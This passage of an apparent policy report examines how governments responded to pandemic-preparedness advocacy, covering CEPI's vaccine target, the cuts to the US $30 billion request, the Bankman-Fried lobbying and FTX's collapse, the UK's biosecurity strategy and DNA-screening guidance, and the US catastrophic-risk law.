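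The hardest part is proving that the vaccine works, since waiting for enough infections in a large trial can easily take months. To meet the target, regulators would probably have to allow some use based on early immune results and what they already knew about similar vaccines. That could be a good tradeoff in a deadly pandemic, but people who distrusted vaccines approved in 11 months may also distrust one approved in three.

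Modellers at Imperial College London and CEPI estimated that meeting the target for COVID-19 could have prevented more than eight million deaths. Their estimate assumes a working vaccine, but researchers have failed for decades to develop vaccines against some viruses.

The first of the Johns Hopkins centre's Clade X goals in 2018 was much the same as this target, so the centre can fairly claim to have been early. But CEPI and the British government made it an international target, and drug companies and vaccine scientists had been working towards faster development for years. The centre's advice may have helped, though the target would probably exist without it.

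### Less than CEPI asked for

Governments endorsed the target, but pledges fell well short of what CEPI requested. It sought $3.5 billion for its work from 2022 to 2026. At a summit in London in March 2022, governments and foundations pledged just over $1.5 billion, about 43% of the request. The Gates Foundation and Wellcome had each promised $150 million before the summit.

The timing was poor, because Russia had invaded Ukraine less than two weeks earlier and many governments had borrowed heavily to get through the pandemic. Still, the sum CEPI wanted was tiny compared with the trillions of dollars that COVID-19 had cost them. CEPI had also just shown what early funding could do, so if a good record were enough to win money, it was the organisation most likely to get it. CEPI did gain from the pandemic, with pledges more than three times what it had started with in 2017, but they fell far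 short of its plan.

Donors were just as reluctant to support other international funds. In 2022 the WHO and the World Bank estimated that poorer countries needed an extra $10.5 billion a year from abroad to prepare for pandemics. That November the G20 launched the Pandemic Fund, hosted by the World Bank, with about $1.4 billion in pledges, enough to cover less than two months of the estimated need.

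CEPI's next funding period starts in 2027, and governments are now less generous with foreign aid than they were in 2022. Berger cites this decline as one reason private donors have more good opportunities to give. Private money could fill some gaps, but Coefficient Giving does not count vaccines among its main biosecurity priorities. Its entire biosecurity funding for 2026 up to the autumn would have covered less than a tenth of the shortfall in CEPI's 2022 appeal.

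## Why did the $30 billion campaign in Congress fail?

In March 2021 President Biden asked Congress for $30 billion to prepare the United States for future pandemics. By November congressional Democrats had cut this by about 90%, and the Senate then failed to pass the bill containing the rest. The health-security institutes and Guarding Against Pandemics, a new lobbying group that had roots in effective altruism and was backed by a cryptocurrency billionaire, supported the request. COVID-19 was still killing more than a thousand Americans a day for much of that autumn, so Congress was about as attentive to pandemics as the campaigners could have hoped.

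### From $30 billion to $2.7 billion

The $30 billion request was part of the $2.3 trillion American Jobs Plan. Over four years, the money would have paid for medical stockpiles, faster development of vaccines and treatments, and training for outbreak responders. Congress had just provided $10 billion for preparedness in the American Rescue Plan, but public health advocates thought this far too little, according to The Hill's *Democrats consider scaling back new funds to fight next pandemic*. In late June, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and 24 other organisations wrote to Congress in support of the full $30 billion.

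Democrats split Biden's proposals into two bills. The infrastructure bill needed Republican votes and contained none of the $30 billion, as The Fiscal Times' *Is Congress Shortchanging Pandemic Preparedness Funding?* (2021) reported, citing the columnist Catherine Rampell. The pandemic money therefore depended on a social spending bill of up to $3.5 trillion, later called Build Back Better. Democrats planned to pass it through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve budget measures by a simple majority. They had half the seats and the vice president's tie-breaking vote, so any one Democratic senator could stop the bill.

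At the end of July, unnamed sources told The Hill that Democrats might reduce the $30 billion to as little as $5 billion. Patty Murray, who chaired the Senate health committee and wanted the full amount, said only "we'll see where we get". In August, Bloomberg Government's *HEALTH CARE BRIEFING* reported that Ritchie Torres, a first-term congressman from New York, had met House leaders and got no assurance from them.

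In September the White House cut its request by about half. The first House version of the bill included slightly more than the new figure, but Democrats then halved the bill's total cost to satisfy doubters in their own party and cut most of the preparedness money.

| Date | Step | Money for preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Biden's American Jobs Plan | $30bn |
| Late July 2021 | Reported proposal among congressional Democrats | as little as $5bn |
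| 3 September 2021 | New White House request | at least $15bn |
| 27 September 2021 | First House version of the bill ($3.5tn in all) | $15.8bn |
| November 2021 | Revised House version ($1.75tn in all) | $3bn |

KFF's *Public Health Infrastructure and Pandemic Preparedness Provisions* (2021) breaks down the $3 billion. Public health laboratories would have received $1.4 billion, developing, making and stockpiling vaccines, drugs and equipment $1.3 billion, and laboratories and computer systems at the Food and Drug Administration $300 million. The first two items add up to the $2.7 billion that campaigners later quoted.

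The bill also contained $7 billion for the everyday work of health departments and the CDC, which would have helped in a pandemic. The Hill's *Critics say Congress falling short on pandemic preparedness* included that money and put the total at $10 billion, a third of the original request. Anita Cicero of the Johns Hopkins centre welcomed the $7 billion but thought the $1.3 billion was far too little to develop vaccines for whole families of viruses in advance.

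The House passed the bill on 19 November 2021, but the Senate never took it up, according to Ballotpedia's *Build Back Better Act*. Senator Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat who had long objected to its cost, announced in December that he would vote against it. Congress reused the bill's number the next summer for the Inflation Reduction Act. That act dealt mainly with climate, health costs and taxes, and did not revive the pandemic programme.

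### What the White House wanted to buy

The September request came with a much larger plan, the White House's *American Pandemic Preparedness* (2021), which would have cost $65.3 billion over seven to ten years, on top of existing spending. Eric Lander, Biden's science adviser, presented the plan with Beth Cameron, formerly of NTI.

Nearly two-thirds of the money, $41 billion, was for vaccines, treatments and tests. The plan shared the 100-day vaccine target that the G7 had endorsed in June and aimed to produce enough doses for all Americans within 130 days and for the world within 200. Another $3.1 billion would have gone towards better protective equipment and cleaner indoor air, and the same amount towards early-warning systems.

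White House officials also wrote that the next pandemic could be far worse than COVID-19, and that somebody might develop a contagious biological weapon. Existential-risk researchers had worried about this for years. The plan set aside only $2 billion, or 3% of the total, for preventing laboratory accidents and deterring weapons, though vaccines for every virus family could also help against some engineered viruses.

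The economic argument for the plan started from officials' estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, including the value of lives lost and illness. If a similar pandemic came every 20 years, the average cost would be $800 billion a year. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, more cautiously assumed one every 100 years, which gives $160 billion a year. The plan would have cost at most about $9.3 billion a year, so it would have paid for itself by preventing 6% of the expected loss under the cautious assumption, or a little over 1% under the other. This argument assumes that the spending would have worked, but unlike the case Millett and Snyder-Beattie made in 2017, it does not depend on the value of future generations.

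Lander wanted a full-time "Mission Control" at the health department to run the programme, much as NASA had run the Apollo moon landings. A reporter pointed out that a Blue Ribbon commission had recommended putting the vice-president's office in charge of such work. Lander replied that a project with so many full-time staff would not fit in the White House, according to The American Presidency Project's transcript, *On-the-Record Press Call by Office of Science and Technology Policy Director* (2021). Asked whether Congress would provide the $15 billion, he said he was "very optimistic".

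### Guarding Against Pandemics

Gabe Bankman-Fried founded Guarding Against Pandemics in July 2020, when he was a junior aide to a congressman from Illinois. His older brother Sam, who had made a fortune from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, funded it. Both had been traders at Jane Street, and both supported effective altruism. Gabe told Lee Harris, who wrote about the campaign for *The American Prospect* in September 2021, that he looked for good causes the way a trader looks for good bets that other people have missed.

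The group first asked Congress for the full $30 billion. After the cuts, it asked for an extra $2.5 billion for BARDA, the federal agency that helps companies develop vaccines, tests and drugs for emergencies. That would have roughly tripled the $1.3 billion in the bill.

Guarding Against Pandemics lobbied in the usual Washington way. *Before the FTX Collapse, SBF's Brother Invested Millions to Prevent a Pandemic*, Diamond's investigation for *The Washington Post*, found that the group had spent over $1 million on lobbying in a year and employed at least 26 lobbyists, including a former senior aide to Manchin. It also hired the firm of Tom Ridge, co-chair of the Blue Ribbon panel that Open Philanthropy had funded. The filings in ProPublica's *Lobbying by Guarding Against Pandemics* list former aides to leading members of both parties. InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that tracks political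 groups, says the group also advertised in the home states of Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema, another Democratic senator whose vote was in doubt.

Diamond estimated that the brothers and their network spent at least $70 million on pandemic prevention, including research grants and election spending, from October 2021 until FTX collapsed. This was more than twice what Open Philanthropy spent on biosecurity in all of 2024. The money helped them meet Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, and Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate. But one pandemic expert told Diamond that the brothers seemed earnest and well-meaning but without clear goals.

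The campaigners tried to keep the issue quiet. Sam Bankman-Fried told Harris that few people had made pandemic prevention part of their political identity, and he feared that a partisan fight would leave it stuck in Congress. That fear was reasonable after a year of arguments over masks and lockdowns. He wanted to make rapid containment a routine budget line before the next outbreak forced people to choose between their health and their freedom. But keeping the issue quiet also meant that few voters would notice if Congress removed the line.

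### The PREVENT Pandemics Act

Murray was also working with Richard Burr, a Republican senator from North Carolina, on a separate bill, the PREVENT Pandemics Act. It had a better chance of becoming law because it had support from both parties, but it could not replace the lost money. Most of it authorised programmes, which means it permitted agencies to run them and Congress to fund them, but Congress would still have to vote for the money separately.

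The Institute for Progress' *Preventing Pandemics Requires Funding* (2022) compared the Senate's March 2022 draft with the White House plan. The White House wanted $24.2 billion for vaccines. The draft would have required an official to report annually on progress with vaccines and other medical defences, but authorised no new money to develop them. It authorised only "such sums as may be necessary" for state stockpiles. The institute was more hopeful about a proposed White House pandemic office, which could press for funding later.

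Congress passed a version of the act in December 2022 as part of a large spending law. The act created the office, required the Senate to confirm future directors of the CDC, and authorised work such as disease surveillance and stockpiling, but it did not fund the White House plan. The new office put a permanent pandemic staff close to the president. This was closer to what the Blue Ribbon panel had wanted than Lander's Mission Control was, although the vice-president would not lead the office.

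Guarding Against Pandemics lobbied on this bill too. It is hard to tell how much the group contributed, because Murray and Burr led committees with their own staff and had reasons to respond to COVID-19 without prompting.

### Carrick Flynn's campaign

The Bankman-Frieds also tried to elect people who cared about pandemics. Guarding Against Pandemics vetted candidates from both parties, and a separate political committee, Protect Our Future, campaigned for some of the Democrats, according to NBC News' *Brothers behind Democrats' 'crypto PAC' say they're actually pandemic-focused*. Sam Bankman-Fried provided $27 million of the $28.5 million the committee raised in 2022, according to federal figures reported by The Star News Network (2022).

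Protect Our Future made its largest bet, more than $11 million, on Carrick Flynn, a political newcomer who had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and was running in the Democratic primary for a new congressional seat in Oregon. His campaign manager, Avital Balwit, told Willamette Week (2022) that he was running because Congress needed people who knew how to prevent another pandemic. Willamette Week's *Crypto-Backed Oregon Congressional Candidate Loses to Andrea Salinas* (2022) put total spending behind him at $13 million.

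Flynn lost badly on 17 May 2022. With about 92% of the vote counted, GameTimePA's *2022 Oregon U.S. House* (2022) shows him with 18.6%, against 36.6% for Andrea Salinas, a state legislator. Protect Our Future had spent almost $900 for each of the 12,499 votes he had by then.

The result is poor evidence of what Oregonians thought about pandemics. Salinas already held office in the state, and she and other opponents attacked Flynn's backers for propping up an unknown, as OPB's *Andrea Salinas wins Democratic primary for new Oregon congressional district* (2022) reported. The House Democratic leadership's campaign committee also backed Flynn. NBC News' *With House primary win in Oregon* reported that this angered Latino Democrats, who saw a chance to elect Oregon's first Latina member of Congress. A candidate with the same interests and less outside money might have done better or gone unnoticed.

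### The California ballot measure

In September 2021, while the federal bill was still pending, Anna Maybach and Max Henderson, a start-up investor and former Google executive, filed a ballot measure in California. It would have added 0.75% to the tax on personal income above $5 million for ten years, raising $500 million to $1.5 billion a year. Half would have gone to a new California Institute for Pandemic Prevention, a quarter to public health programmes and a quarter to making schools safer from disease.

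The institute would have funded sequencing of all the genetic material in a sample, a method that can reveal a germ nobody is looking for. The institute could have received $2.5 billion to $7.5 billion over ten years, and even the low estimate was close to the $2.7 billion in Build Back Better.

Two donors provided almost all of the money for the California ballot initiative campaign. Ballotpedia's *California Pandemic Early Detection and Prevention Institute Initiative (2024)* lists about $12.0 million from Guarding Against Pandemics and $10.3 million from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. The campaign collected about 1.1 million valid signatures, more than the 997,139 it needed.

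However, in the summer of 2022, four months before FTX failed, the measure's backers decided against a vote that November. They deliberately submitted the signatures one day late, which moved the measure to the 2024 ballot, according to KFF Health News' *California’s Public Health Tax Is Dead for the Year*. Henderson said that the economy had replaced the pandemic in voters' minds and that they were becoming more sceptical of higher taxes. Governor Gavin Newsom had never publicly supported the measure, and the state had just added $300 million a year for public health without raising taxes.

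Fundraising dried up during the delay, after Bankman-Fried's conviction for fraud and as interest in pandemics faded. By 31 March 2024 the campaign had $28.56 left, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Deals would pull pandemic preparedness, children’s health measures from November ballot* (2024). That June, Henderson agreed to withdraw the measure in return for Newsom's promise to sign a bill broadening a small state medical research programme to include technologies for preventing pandemics. The campaign had spent more than $22 million, and the deal included no extra money.

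### Why Democrats cut the money

FTX's collapse in November 2022 cannot explain cuts that Democrats made in 2021. Distrust of cryptocurrency money is also a weak explanation. Sam Bankman-Fried began giving to Protect Our Future in February 2022, after the bill had died, and suspicion of his motives grew with his political donations. Lobbying by the Bankman-Fried brothers in 2021 may have put off a few members, but press reports on the cuts gave other reasons. Distrust of crypto money better explains Flynn's defeat.

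A lack of demand from voters explains more of the failure, although one poll appears to contradict this. Common Dreams' *'Stunning': Democrats Considering Major Cuts to Future Pandemic Preparedness* reported that Data for Progress found 71% of voters supported the $30 billion, including 60% of Republicans. Data for Progress was working with Guarding Against Pandemics by that autumn. Even if the poll was accurate, it measured whether people liked the idea, and members of Congress deciding what to cut also consider who will complain.

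Two second-hand accounts suggest that pandemic preparedness was a priority for few constituents or members of Congress. A former senior Biden official who had dealt with Congress on the bill reportedly said the White House could not fight effectively for the money because constituents were not demanding it. Gabe Bankman-Fried reportedly told an effective altruist conference in 2022 that Democratic leaders had asked members for their top three priorities, and that few or none had named pandemic preparedness. The person who relayed both accounts was recalling the talk from memory, and no member of Congress has publicly confirmed the story.

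Eric Levitz of *New York* magazine, quoted by Common Dreams, explained why public demand for pandemic preparedness is rare. The people who will die in the next pandemic do not know who they are, so they cannot organise. If Democrats had dropped new dental and hearing benefits for older Americans, AARP, a very large group that lobbies for those Americans, would have protested at once. Torres similarly told The Hill that pandemic preparedness had less organised support than issues such as climate change.

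Competition for money also mattered, but it cannot explain the size of the cut. Between September and November 2021, Democrats cut the whole bill by 50%, its spending on public health infrastructure by 55%, and its spending on preparedness by 81%. If preparedness had shrunk in proportion to the bill, it would have kept $7.9 billion instead of $3 billion. The original $30 billion was less than 1% of the $3.5 trillion bill, so cutting it freed little for anything else. Some Democrats were already considering the cut to $5 billion in July, before the bill had shrunk.

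Biden's officials clearly wanted the money, but they did not make it a condition of any deal. The White House did not respond when The Hill asked in July whether it still wanted the full $30 billion, and in September it publicly settled for half. It also gave no answer when a reporter asked that autumn whether the remaining money was enough. This silence is only weak evidence that the White House did not try hard enough, since officials may have been pressing members in private. The first House version contained three times the amount that Democrats had reportedly been considering in July, so somebody's pressure probably worked for a while. In its March 2022 budget, the administration asked for more than $80 billion over five years, which Congress did not provide.

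The campaign's quiet approach probably made this worse. Polite requests from experts and former officials were a good way to get $30 billion into a proposal, because that took only a few sympathetic people in the White House. Keeping the money there required members of Congress to fear the consequences of removing it. A louder campaign might have led Republicans to attack the plan and some moderate Democrats to avoid it. But the campaigners had little Republican support to lose in 2021, because the infrastructure bill had already left out the money and no Republican was going to vote for the social spending bill.

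Even a perfect campaign might have won nothing, because Manchin's opposition defeated the entire bill. The campaigners had hired his former aide and advertised in his state, but he objected to the cost of the whole package. To pass, the pandemic money would have had to be included in the infrastructure law or, later, the Inflation Reduction Act. Neither law included it, most likely because voters and members of Congress weren't demanding it.

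### What FTX's collapse changed

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, after it emerged that the company had used customers' money to support a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned. He was the second-largest donor to Democrats in that year's elections, and Stars and Stripes (2022) reported that his money and his influence in Washington had disappeared by that day.

The FTX Future Fund lost its money at the same time. This was a charitable fund for projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and it had promised more than $25 million for biosecurity. Its leaders resigned the day before the bankruptcy and apologised for grants they expected would never be paid. Diamond describes several recipients of its promises:

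- HelixNano, a company working on new coronavirus vaccines, $10 million;
- a global health centre at Stanford University, $1.5 million;
- scientists at the University of Ottawa studying how to rid plastic surfaces of viruses, $250,000;
- a recent law graduate working at the Johns Hopkins centre, $175,000.

Some grantees had already received part of their money and had to worry that FTX's creditors might demand it back. Stanford withdrew its announcement of the grant. The Bankman-Fried family's foundation had promised the news organisation ProPublica $5 million for reporting on pandemics and biological threats. ProPublica (2022) said that December that it would return the $1.6 million it had received. Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins centre still praised the Future Fund's work as forward-looking. His centre had little at stake, since it had Open Philanthropy and other donors.

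Guarding Against Pandemics was in much worse trouble because it depended on one family. Gabe Bankman-Fried resigned, a communications firm stopped working for the group within days, and the interim director said its future was uncertain. The Johns Hopkins centre could still ask Congress for money, but the cause had lost its best-funded lobbying group.

The damage to its reputation is harder to measure. Diamond found that politicians who had welcomed Bankman-Fried's donations were distancing themselves from him and that grant recipients were cutting ties. People in Washington had already wondered whether pandemics were a way for him to win friends before Congress wrote rules for cryptocurrency. Even an adviser to the family told Diamond he was certain of Gabe's sincerity but not of Sam's. Fox News reported that critics on Twitter mocked *The Washington Post* for presenting the collapse as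 a loss for pandemic prevention. The investment newsletter Hedgeye predicted that the scandal would speed up a retreat from pandemic preparedness.

Later reports made the political spending look worse. In a congressional primary in Vermont, Guarding Against Pandemics at first liked Molly Gray for her interest in preparedness, but turned against her after an awkward video call. More than $1 million from Bankman-Fried's circle then went to supporting her rival, and Gray's team did not know the source, according to Puck.

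Effective altruism suffered more directly because Bankman-Fried had been its most famous donor. Dustin Moskovitz, who had paid for much of the California campaign through Open Philanthropy's sister fund, wrote that the movement had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's misconduct or given him a convenient excuse for it, and that either was bad (Fortune, 2022).

Members of Congress seem to have judged the cause separately from the donor, at least at first. About six weeks after the bankruptcy, they passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act as part of a spending law that drew votes from both parties. But the act needed little new money, and the campaign for tens of billions of dollars had failed a year earlier.

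## Which of their policies did governments adopt?

Governments adopted many of the network's cheaper proposals, but Congress refused to fund the largest plans. Britain made a minister responsible for biological threats and began sequencing hospital samples to look for unknown germs. The United States ordered a study of catastrophic risks, wrote rules on buying synthetic DNA, and then restricted dangerous research on viruses.

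A proposal that resembles a later policy did not necessarily cause it. The best evidence of influence is a record that officials acted on a group's advice. Consultation is weaker evidence, because officials consult many people and ignore much of the advice they get. Sometimes a group and a government agreed, but nothing connects the advice to the decision. COVID-19 made such agreement likely, because it gave governments their own reasons to prepare for the next pandemic.

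### Britain's neglected first strategy

Britain published its first Biological Security Strategy in July 2018. It covered natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks, but officials did little to carry it out. The board meant to oversee it had apparently met only twice in two years. The government disbanded the ministerial sub-committee above the board in July 2019 because it needed the capacity for Brexit.

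Lord Browne of Ladyton recounted this history at a February 2021 hearing on extreme risks, recorded in the Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning's *Corrected oral evidence* (2021). Cassidy Nelson, a witness then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted a person or body to be accountable for the whole strategy. She also recommended metagenomics, the method of finding unknown germs that California's campaigners later wanted to fund. Catherine Rhodes, a biosecurity researcher at Cambridge, asked for a central unit and a proper implementation plan. She said about a third of the American strategy of the same period dealt with implementation, while the British one had a single page on it.

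Two committee members had ties to the network. Lord Rees, an astronomer, co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), and Browne declared that he worked closely with Rhodes's research group. But the third witness, Opi Outhwaite, a law lecturer at St Mary's University who specialised in animal and plant disease, was at least as critical as the other two. She told the peers that very little of the strategy had been implemented when COVID-19 arrived. Ministers could have learned about the strategy's problems from her, or from the MPs and peers who had already investigated biosecurity in 2020.

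The committee published its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, in December 2021. Its main proposal was an Office for Preparedness and Resilience led by a Government Chief Risk Officer. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank with close ties to effective altruism, had proposed a chief risk officer six months earlier in *Future Proof*, a report co-written by Toby Ord. Neither CLTR nor the committee invented the role, which banks and insurers have had for years. The government did not create the post, but in December 2022 it announced a less independent one, a head of resilience inside the Cabinet Office.

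The peers also objected that the government's secret register of national risks covered only the next two years. The government later extended this to five years for accidents and natural hazards. CLTR had asked for a longer period, but so had others, and the Cabinet Office had commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering to review its methods. Several advisers probably contributed to the change.

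### The 2023 strategy

In June 2023, the UK Government replaced the neglected strategy with the *UK Biological Security Strategy*, which aims to make the country resilient to a range of biological threats by 2030. Each of its 15 intended outcomes has a department in charge, and its implementation plan has short-, medium- and long-term commitments. The lead minister must report to Parliament every year, and a new unit in the Cabinet Office coordinates the work.

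CLTR and CSER published a joint reply that week, *Response to the UK Government's refreshed Biological Security Strategy (BSS)* (Rose, Nelson and colleagues, 2023). In it, they listed the commitments that matched their earlier recommendations. They also reported that they had answered an open call for evidence and then joined a series of roundtable discussions with the Cabinet Office's biological security team.

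| Proposal | Earlier request | What the government did | Best reading of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minister and a senior official in charge | Nelson and other witnesses, 2021 | Appointed both | Consultation; parliamentary critics wanted much the same |
| A detailed implementation plan | Rhodes, 2021; CLTR | Published a plan, but without measurable targets for every outcome | Consultation |
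| Outside checks on the government's work | *Future Proof*, 2021 | Promised an external advisory board | Consultation, with a fairly close match |
| A forum for experts from universities and industry | Submission to a parliamentary inquiry, 2019 | Created a Biosecurity Leadership Council | Consultation; members of the network then joined it |
| Sequencing that can find unknown germs | Nelson, 2021 | Funded pilots in hospitals | Mostly agreement; British scientists were already developing it |
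| Screening of DNA orders | *Future Proof*, 2021 | Issued voluntary guidance in 2024 | Probable influence on the guidance |
| A Government Chief Risk Officer | *Future Proof* and the Lords report, 2021 | Created a head of resilience instead | At most partial influence |

Answering the open call is weak evidence of standing because anyone could do it, but officials chose whom to invite to the roundtables, so an invitation is better evidence. Still, the list of matches comes from organisations with an interest in showing donors that they matter. These organisations had also made many recommendations over the years, so some were bound to resemble the final document.

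Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister and the minister responsible for the UK's new biological security strategy, credited two Commons committees rather than effective altruist or existential-risk groups. In a letter sent with an advance copy to the chair of the Commons science committee, Dowden (2023), in *2023 UK Biological Security Strategy*, wrote that the strategy addressed a number of recommendations from the committees' joint 2021 report. A minister would naturally write this to the chair of one of those committees, so it does not rule out other influences. He also wrote that the government was updating the 2018 framework rather than reinventing it.

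CLTR did get unusual public recognition. The government's press release quoted Nelson, who by then led the think tank's work on biosecurity policy, and she was the only person quoted from outside government. The other three were Dowden, the government's chief scientific adviser, and the head of the UK Health Security Agency. Nelson called the strategy "much-needed" and asked for sustained resources for it. Officials evidently thought her approval was worth having. However, a press office collects quotations after ministers have settled the policy, and it rarely includes critical ones.

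### How much of the £1.5 billion was new?

Probably little or none of the £1.5 billion a year that the UK Government announced for biosecurity was new money. Its press release, *Dowden: world-class crisis capabilities deployed*, opened by promising "unprecedented investment of more than £1.5 billion per year", but later said that spending was "now more than £1.5 billion each year", which describes a total that departments were already spending. On the same day, Dowden (2023) listed the main commitments for Parliament in *UK Biological Security Strategy 2023* without mentioning the money.

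The announcement confused people who followed the subject closely. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience first described the £1.5 billion as an investment accompanying the strategy. In the fuller reply that week, Rose and colleagues commended the government for the money but said it was unclear whether any of it was newly allocated. *Far from watertight*, an article on the technology news site The Stack, wrongly treated the whole sum as funding for a single data system. It also quoted Paul Blakeley of the Tony Blair Institute, who pointed out that £1.5 billion was a fraction of the roughly £410 billion of public money spent on the COVID-19 response.

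A later statement also suggests that the figure was a total of existing budgets, since it refers to a ringfence, which protects a budget without adding to it. Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024) records Dowden telling the Commons in July 2024, after his party had lost power, that one of his last acts in the Cabinet Office had been to announce a ringfence for biological security spending. He asked his successor to keep it so that ministers would not raid the money for day-to-day needs.

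The clearest example of money set aside for the strategy is £15 million from a cross-government security fund to turn promising biosecurity technologies into working systems, described in the UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025). This is 1% of the advertised annual sum. By then, officials had also assessed all biosecurity spending across government in detail, which they would ideally have done before announcing a total.

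The network's members may have helped the government organise its £1.5 billion a year better, but most of that money was going to vaccines, animal health and disease control anyway. If they had persuaded the Treasury to find the money, it would have been by far their largest success anywhere.

### What Britain has delivered

In October 2024 McFadden (2024), the Labour minister who took over from Dowden, told Parliament that the new government had adopted the strategy. The previous strategy had barely survived even while one party remained in power.

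The government has made progress since then, but unevenly. One of its main promises was a Biothreats Radar, which gathers information on human, animal and plant diseases in one place for ministers and officials. Departments received a first version in May 2025. According to the UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), an implementation report published that July, 14 departments and agencies now use the radar, and officials relied on it in 2026 during an outbreak of hantavirus on a cruise ship. The government also ran Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in British history, in which thousands of people responded to a fictional enterovirus over three main days.

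The sequencing that Nelson recommended in 2021 has reached ordinary hospitals. By July 2026, 18 National Health Service sites were setting up metagenomic tests for patients with severe respiratory illness. The tests gave a diagnosis in seven hours on average, while standard ones took two or three days. The government had aimed to expand the testing from 10 hospital trusts to as many as 30. A national programme also collects the results and looks for trends. Last winter it received about 900 samples and found microbes that might explain the illness in more than 90% of them.

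These figures measure how well the tests work on known diseases. A new pathogen might look quite different, and it might first infect people who never reach one of the 18 sites. The government's expanded wastewater testing covers 12 chosen pathogens at 31 sites and would miss an unexpected one. CLTR and others in the network wanted surveillance that does not depend on knowing what to look for, and Britain is still some way from having it nationally.

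The UK Government has also announced larger sums, including £1 billion in June 2025 for a new biosecurity centre at Weybridge in Surrey, the home of its main animal disease laboratories. The planned network of centres also includes £580 million for the defence laboratory at Porton Down and £250 million for a site at Harlow or Harwell (the 2026 report gives both names), bringing the total to £1.83 billion. The government says it is also committing about £1 billion to a new pandemic preparedness strategy.

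Weybridge is a weak example of effective altruist influence, because the old laboratories were in poor condition and farmers and vets had complained about them for years. Vet Times' *Cash row continues as 1 billion biosecurity funding plan unveiled* reported that the centre would probably not be fully operational until 2033 or 2034, at least three years after the strategy's deadline for resilience.

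In King's College London's mostly favourable assessment, *Two years on, Britain's Biological Security Strategy makes strides*, Richard Sullivan and Gemma Bowsher conclude that Britain has largely done what the strategy set out to do, despite a change of government and a weak economy. But they fault officials for saying little about how departments will work together, and for favouring technology over research on how frightened or misinformed people behave. The second criticism could also apply to much of the network's own advice.

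After the strategy came out, CLTR mainly asked for secure funding and for measurable targets, which it wanted by September 2023. Sophie Rose, the lead author of the joint reply, was still asking for the targets when she appeared before peers in April 2024. Piers Millett, who co-wrote the reply, told the same hearing that British funding for projects to stop scientists abroad from misusing biology had "basically disappeared" between the two strategies. He said it had since returned but might not last. The 2026 report puts this funding at a little over £5 million, spread across 52 countries.

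### Voluntary DNA screening

Britain's guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA is the policy with the best evidence of the network's influence. Scientists routinely order stretches of DNA or RNA from commercial suppliers, and someone could try to order the parts of a dangerous virus. To screen an order, the supplier compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, then checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Many large suppliers already do both, but no British law requires it.

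In its 2023 strategy, the government promised only to consider controls on DNA synthesis. It said a proportionate approach "could include" encouraging companies to screen DNA orders and setting requirements for benchtop machines, which let laboratories make DNA themselves. CLTR and CSER wanted a formal commitment to explore regulating both.

Rose and Millett then got a more direct role as members of the new Biosecurity Leadership Council, according to the Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024). Rose was a former fellow at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Millett, co-author of the 2017 cost-effectiveness estimate, now ran the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, which grew out of work at NTI and was about to release a free screening tool. He told the peers that the council had been advising the government on screening,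 including how to balance security against innovation.

The British government published its screening guidance in October 2024 and later wrote that it had done so on the recommendation of the same council, by then renamed the Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel. Few other cases have records showing that people from the network joined an official body, that the body recommended a policy, and that the government adopted it. The panel also had members from industry and universities, so Rose and Millett cannot claim sole credit. American officials had published their own rules six months earlier, which gave Britain another reason to act.

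But the guidance is voluntary. In July 2025 ministers said they could make it compulsory if necessary. A year later, after surveying suppliers and customers, they were still deciding whether to. In 2026 the UK's Starmer government, which has since left office, also promised to look at options for a law on biological risks, including those from AI, "as soon as parliamentary time allows".

AI had already made screening more urgent. In April 2024 Rose told the peers that studies by RAND and OpenAI had found that chatbots gave little help in planning a biological attack. She was more concerned that a chatbot could advise a novice whose experiments kept failing, much as an experienced colleague would. The novice would still need physical materials, so controlling their sale would remain useful however good the advice became. Britain has also set up a permanent team to test whether advanced AI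 could help people misuse chemistry or biology.

### America's biodefence strategy

The national biodefense strategy was a success for the health-security institutes before the pandemic. The Blue Ribbon panel called for one in October 2015, Congress required it the next year, and the first Trump administration published it in September 2018. Open Philanthropy helped fund the panel, though the panel members' contacts in Washington probably mattered more than the money.

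President Biden published a new version in October 2022. It aimed for a test within 12 hours of identifying a new germ, and kept the vaccine targets from the White House plan that Beth Cameron had helped present in September 2021. Former institute staff had therefore helped shape the policy from inside government. However, the G7 had already endorsed the 100-day target, and the White House science office had its own vaccine experts.

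The targets were largely aspirations, because Congress never provided the tens of billions of dollars they required. Without the money, agencies could reorganise their work and run exercises, but they could not build factories or test vaccines for every dangerous family of viruses. The second Trump administration then moved further from the targets. In 2025 it left the White House pandemic office without staff, and in August it began to wind down 22 federal projects, worth almost $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, which are among the quickest to adapt to a new virus.

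### A law about the end of civilisation

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act reads more like the work of existential-risk researchers than any other measure Congress has passed. Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced it in June 2022, and Congress passed it that December as part of the annual defence bill. The act defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction, and global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could seriously harm or set back civilisation worldwide.

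It requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess such risks for the next 30 years, and to repeat the assessment every decade. These risks include severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and AI. The agencies must also plan how to meet people's basic needs after a catastrophe, then test the plan in an exercise.

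Legislators were clearly using concepts that Oxford and Cambridge researchers had spent years developing, and the breadth of the act's list suggests that the legislators were thinking about more than COVID-19. Portman and Peters led the Senate's homeland security committee, and the pandemic had given both reason to worry about whether FEMA could handle a disaster that struck everywhere at once. The act is good evidence that the ideas had influence, but the public record does not show who suggested the wording, so it is unclear which people or groups deserve the credit.

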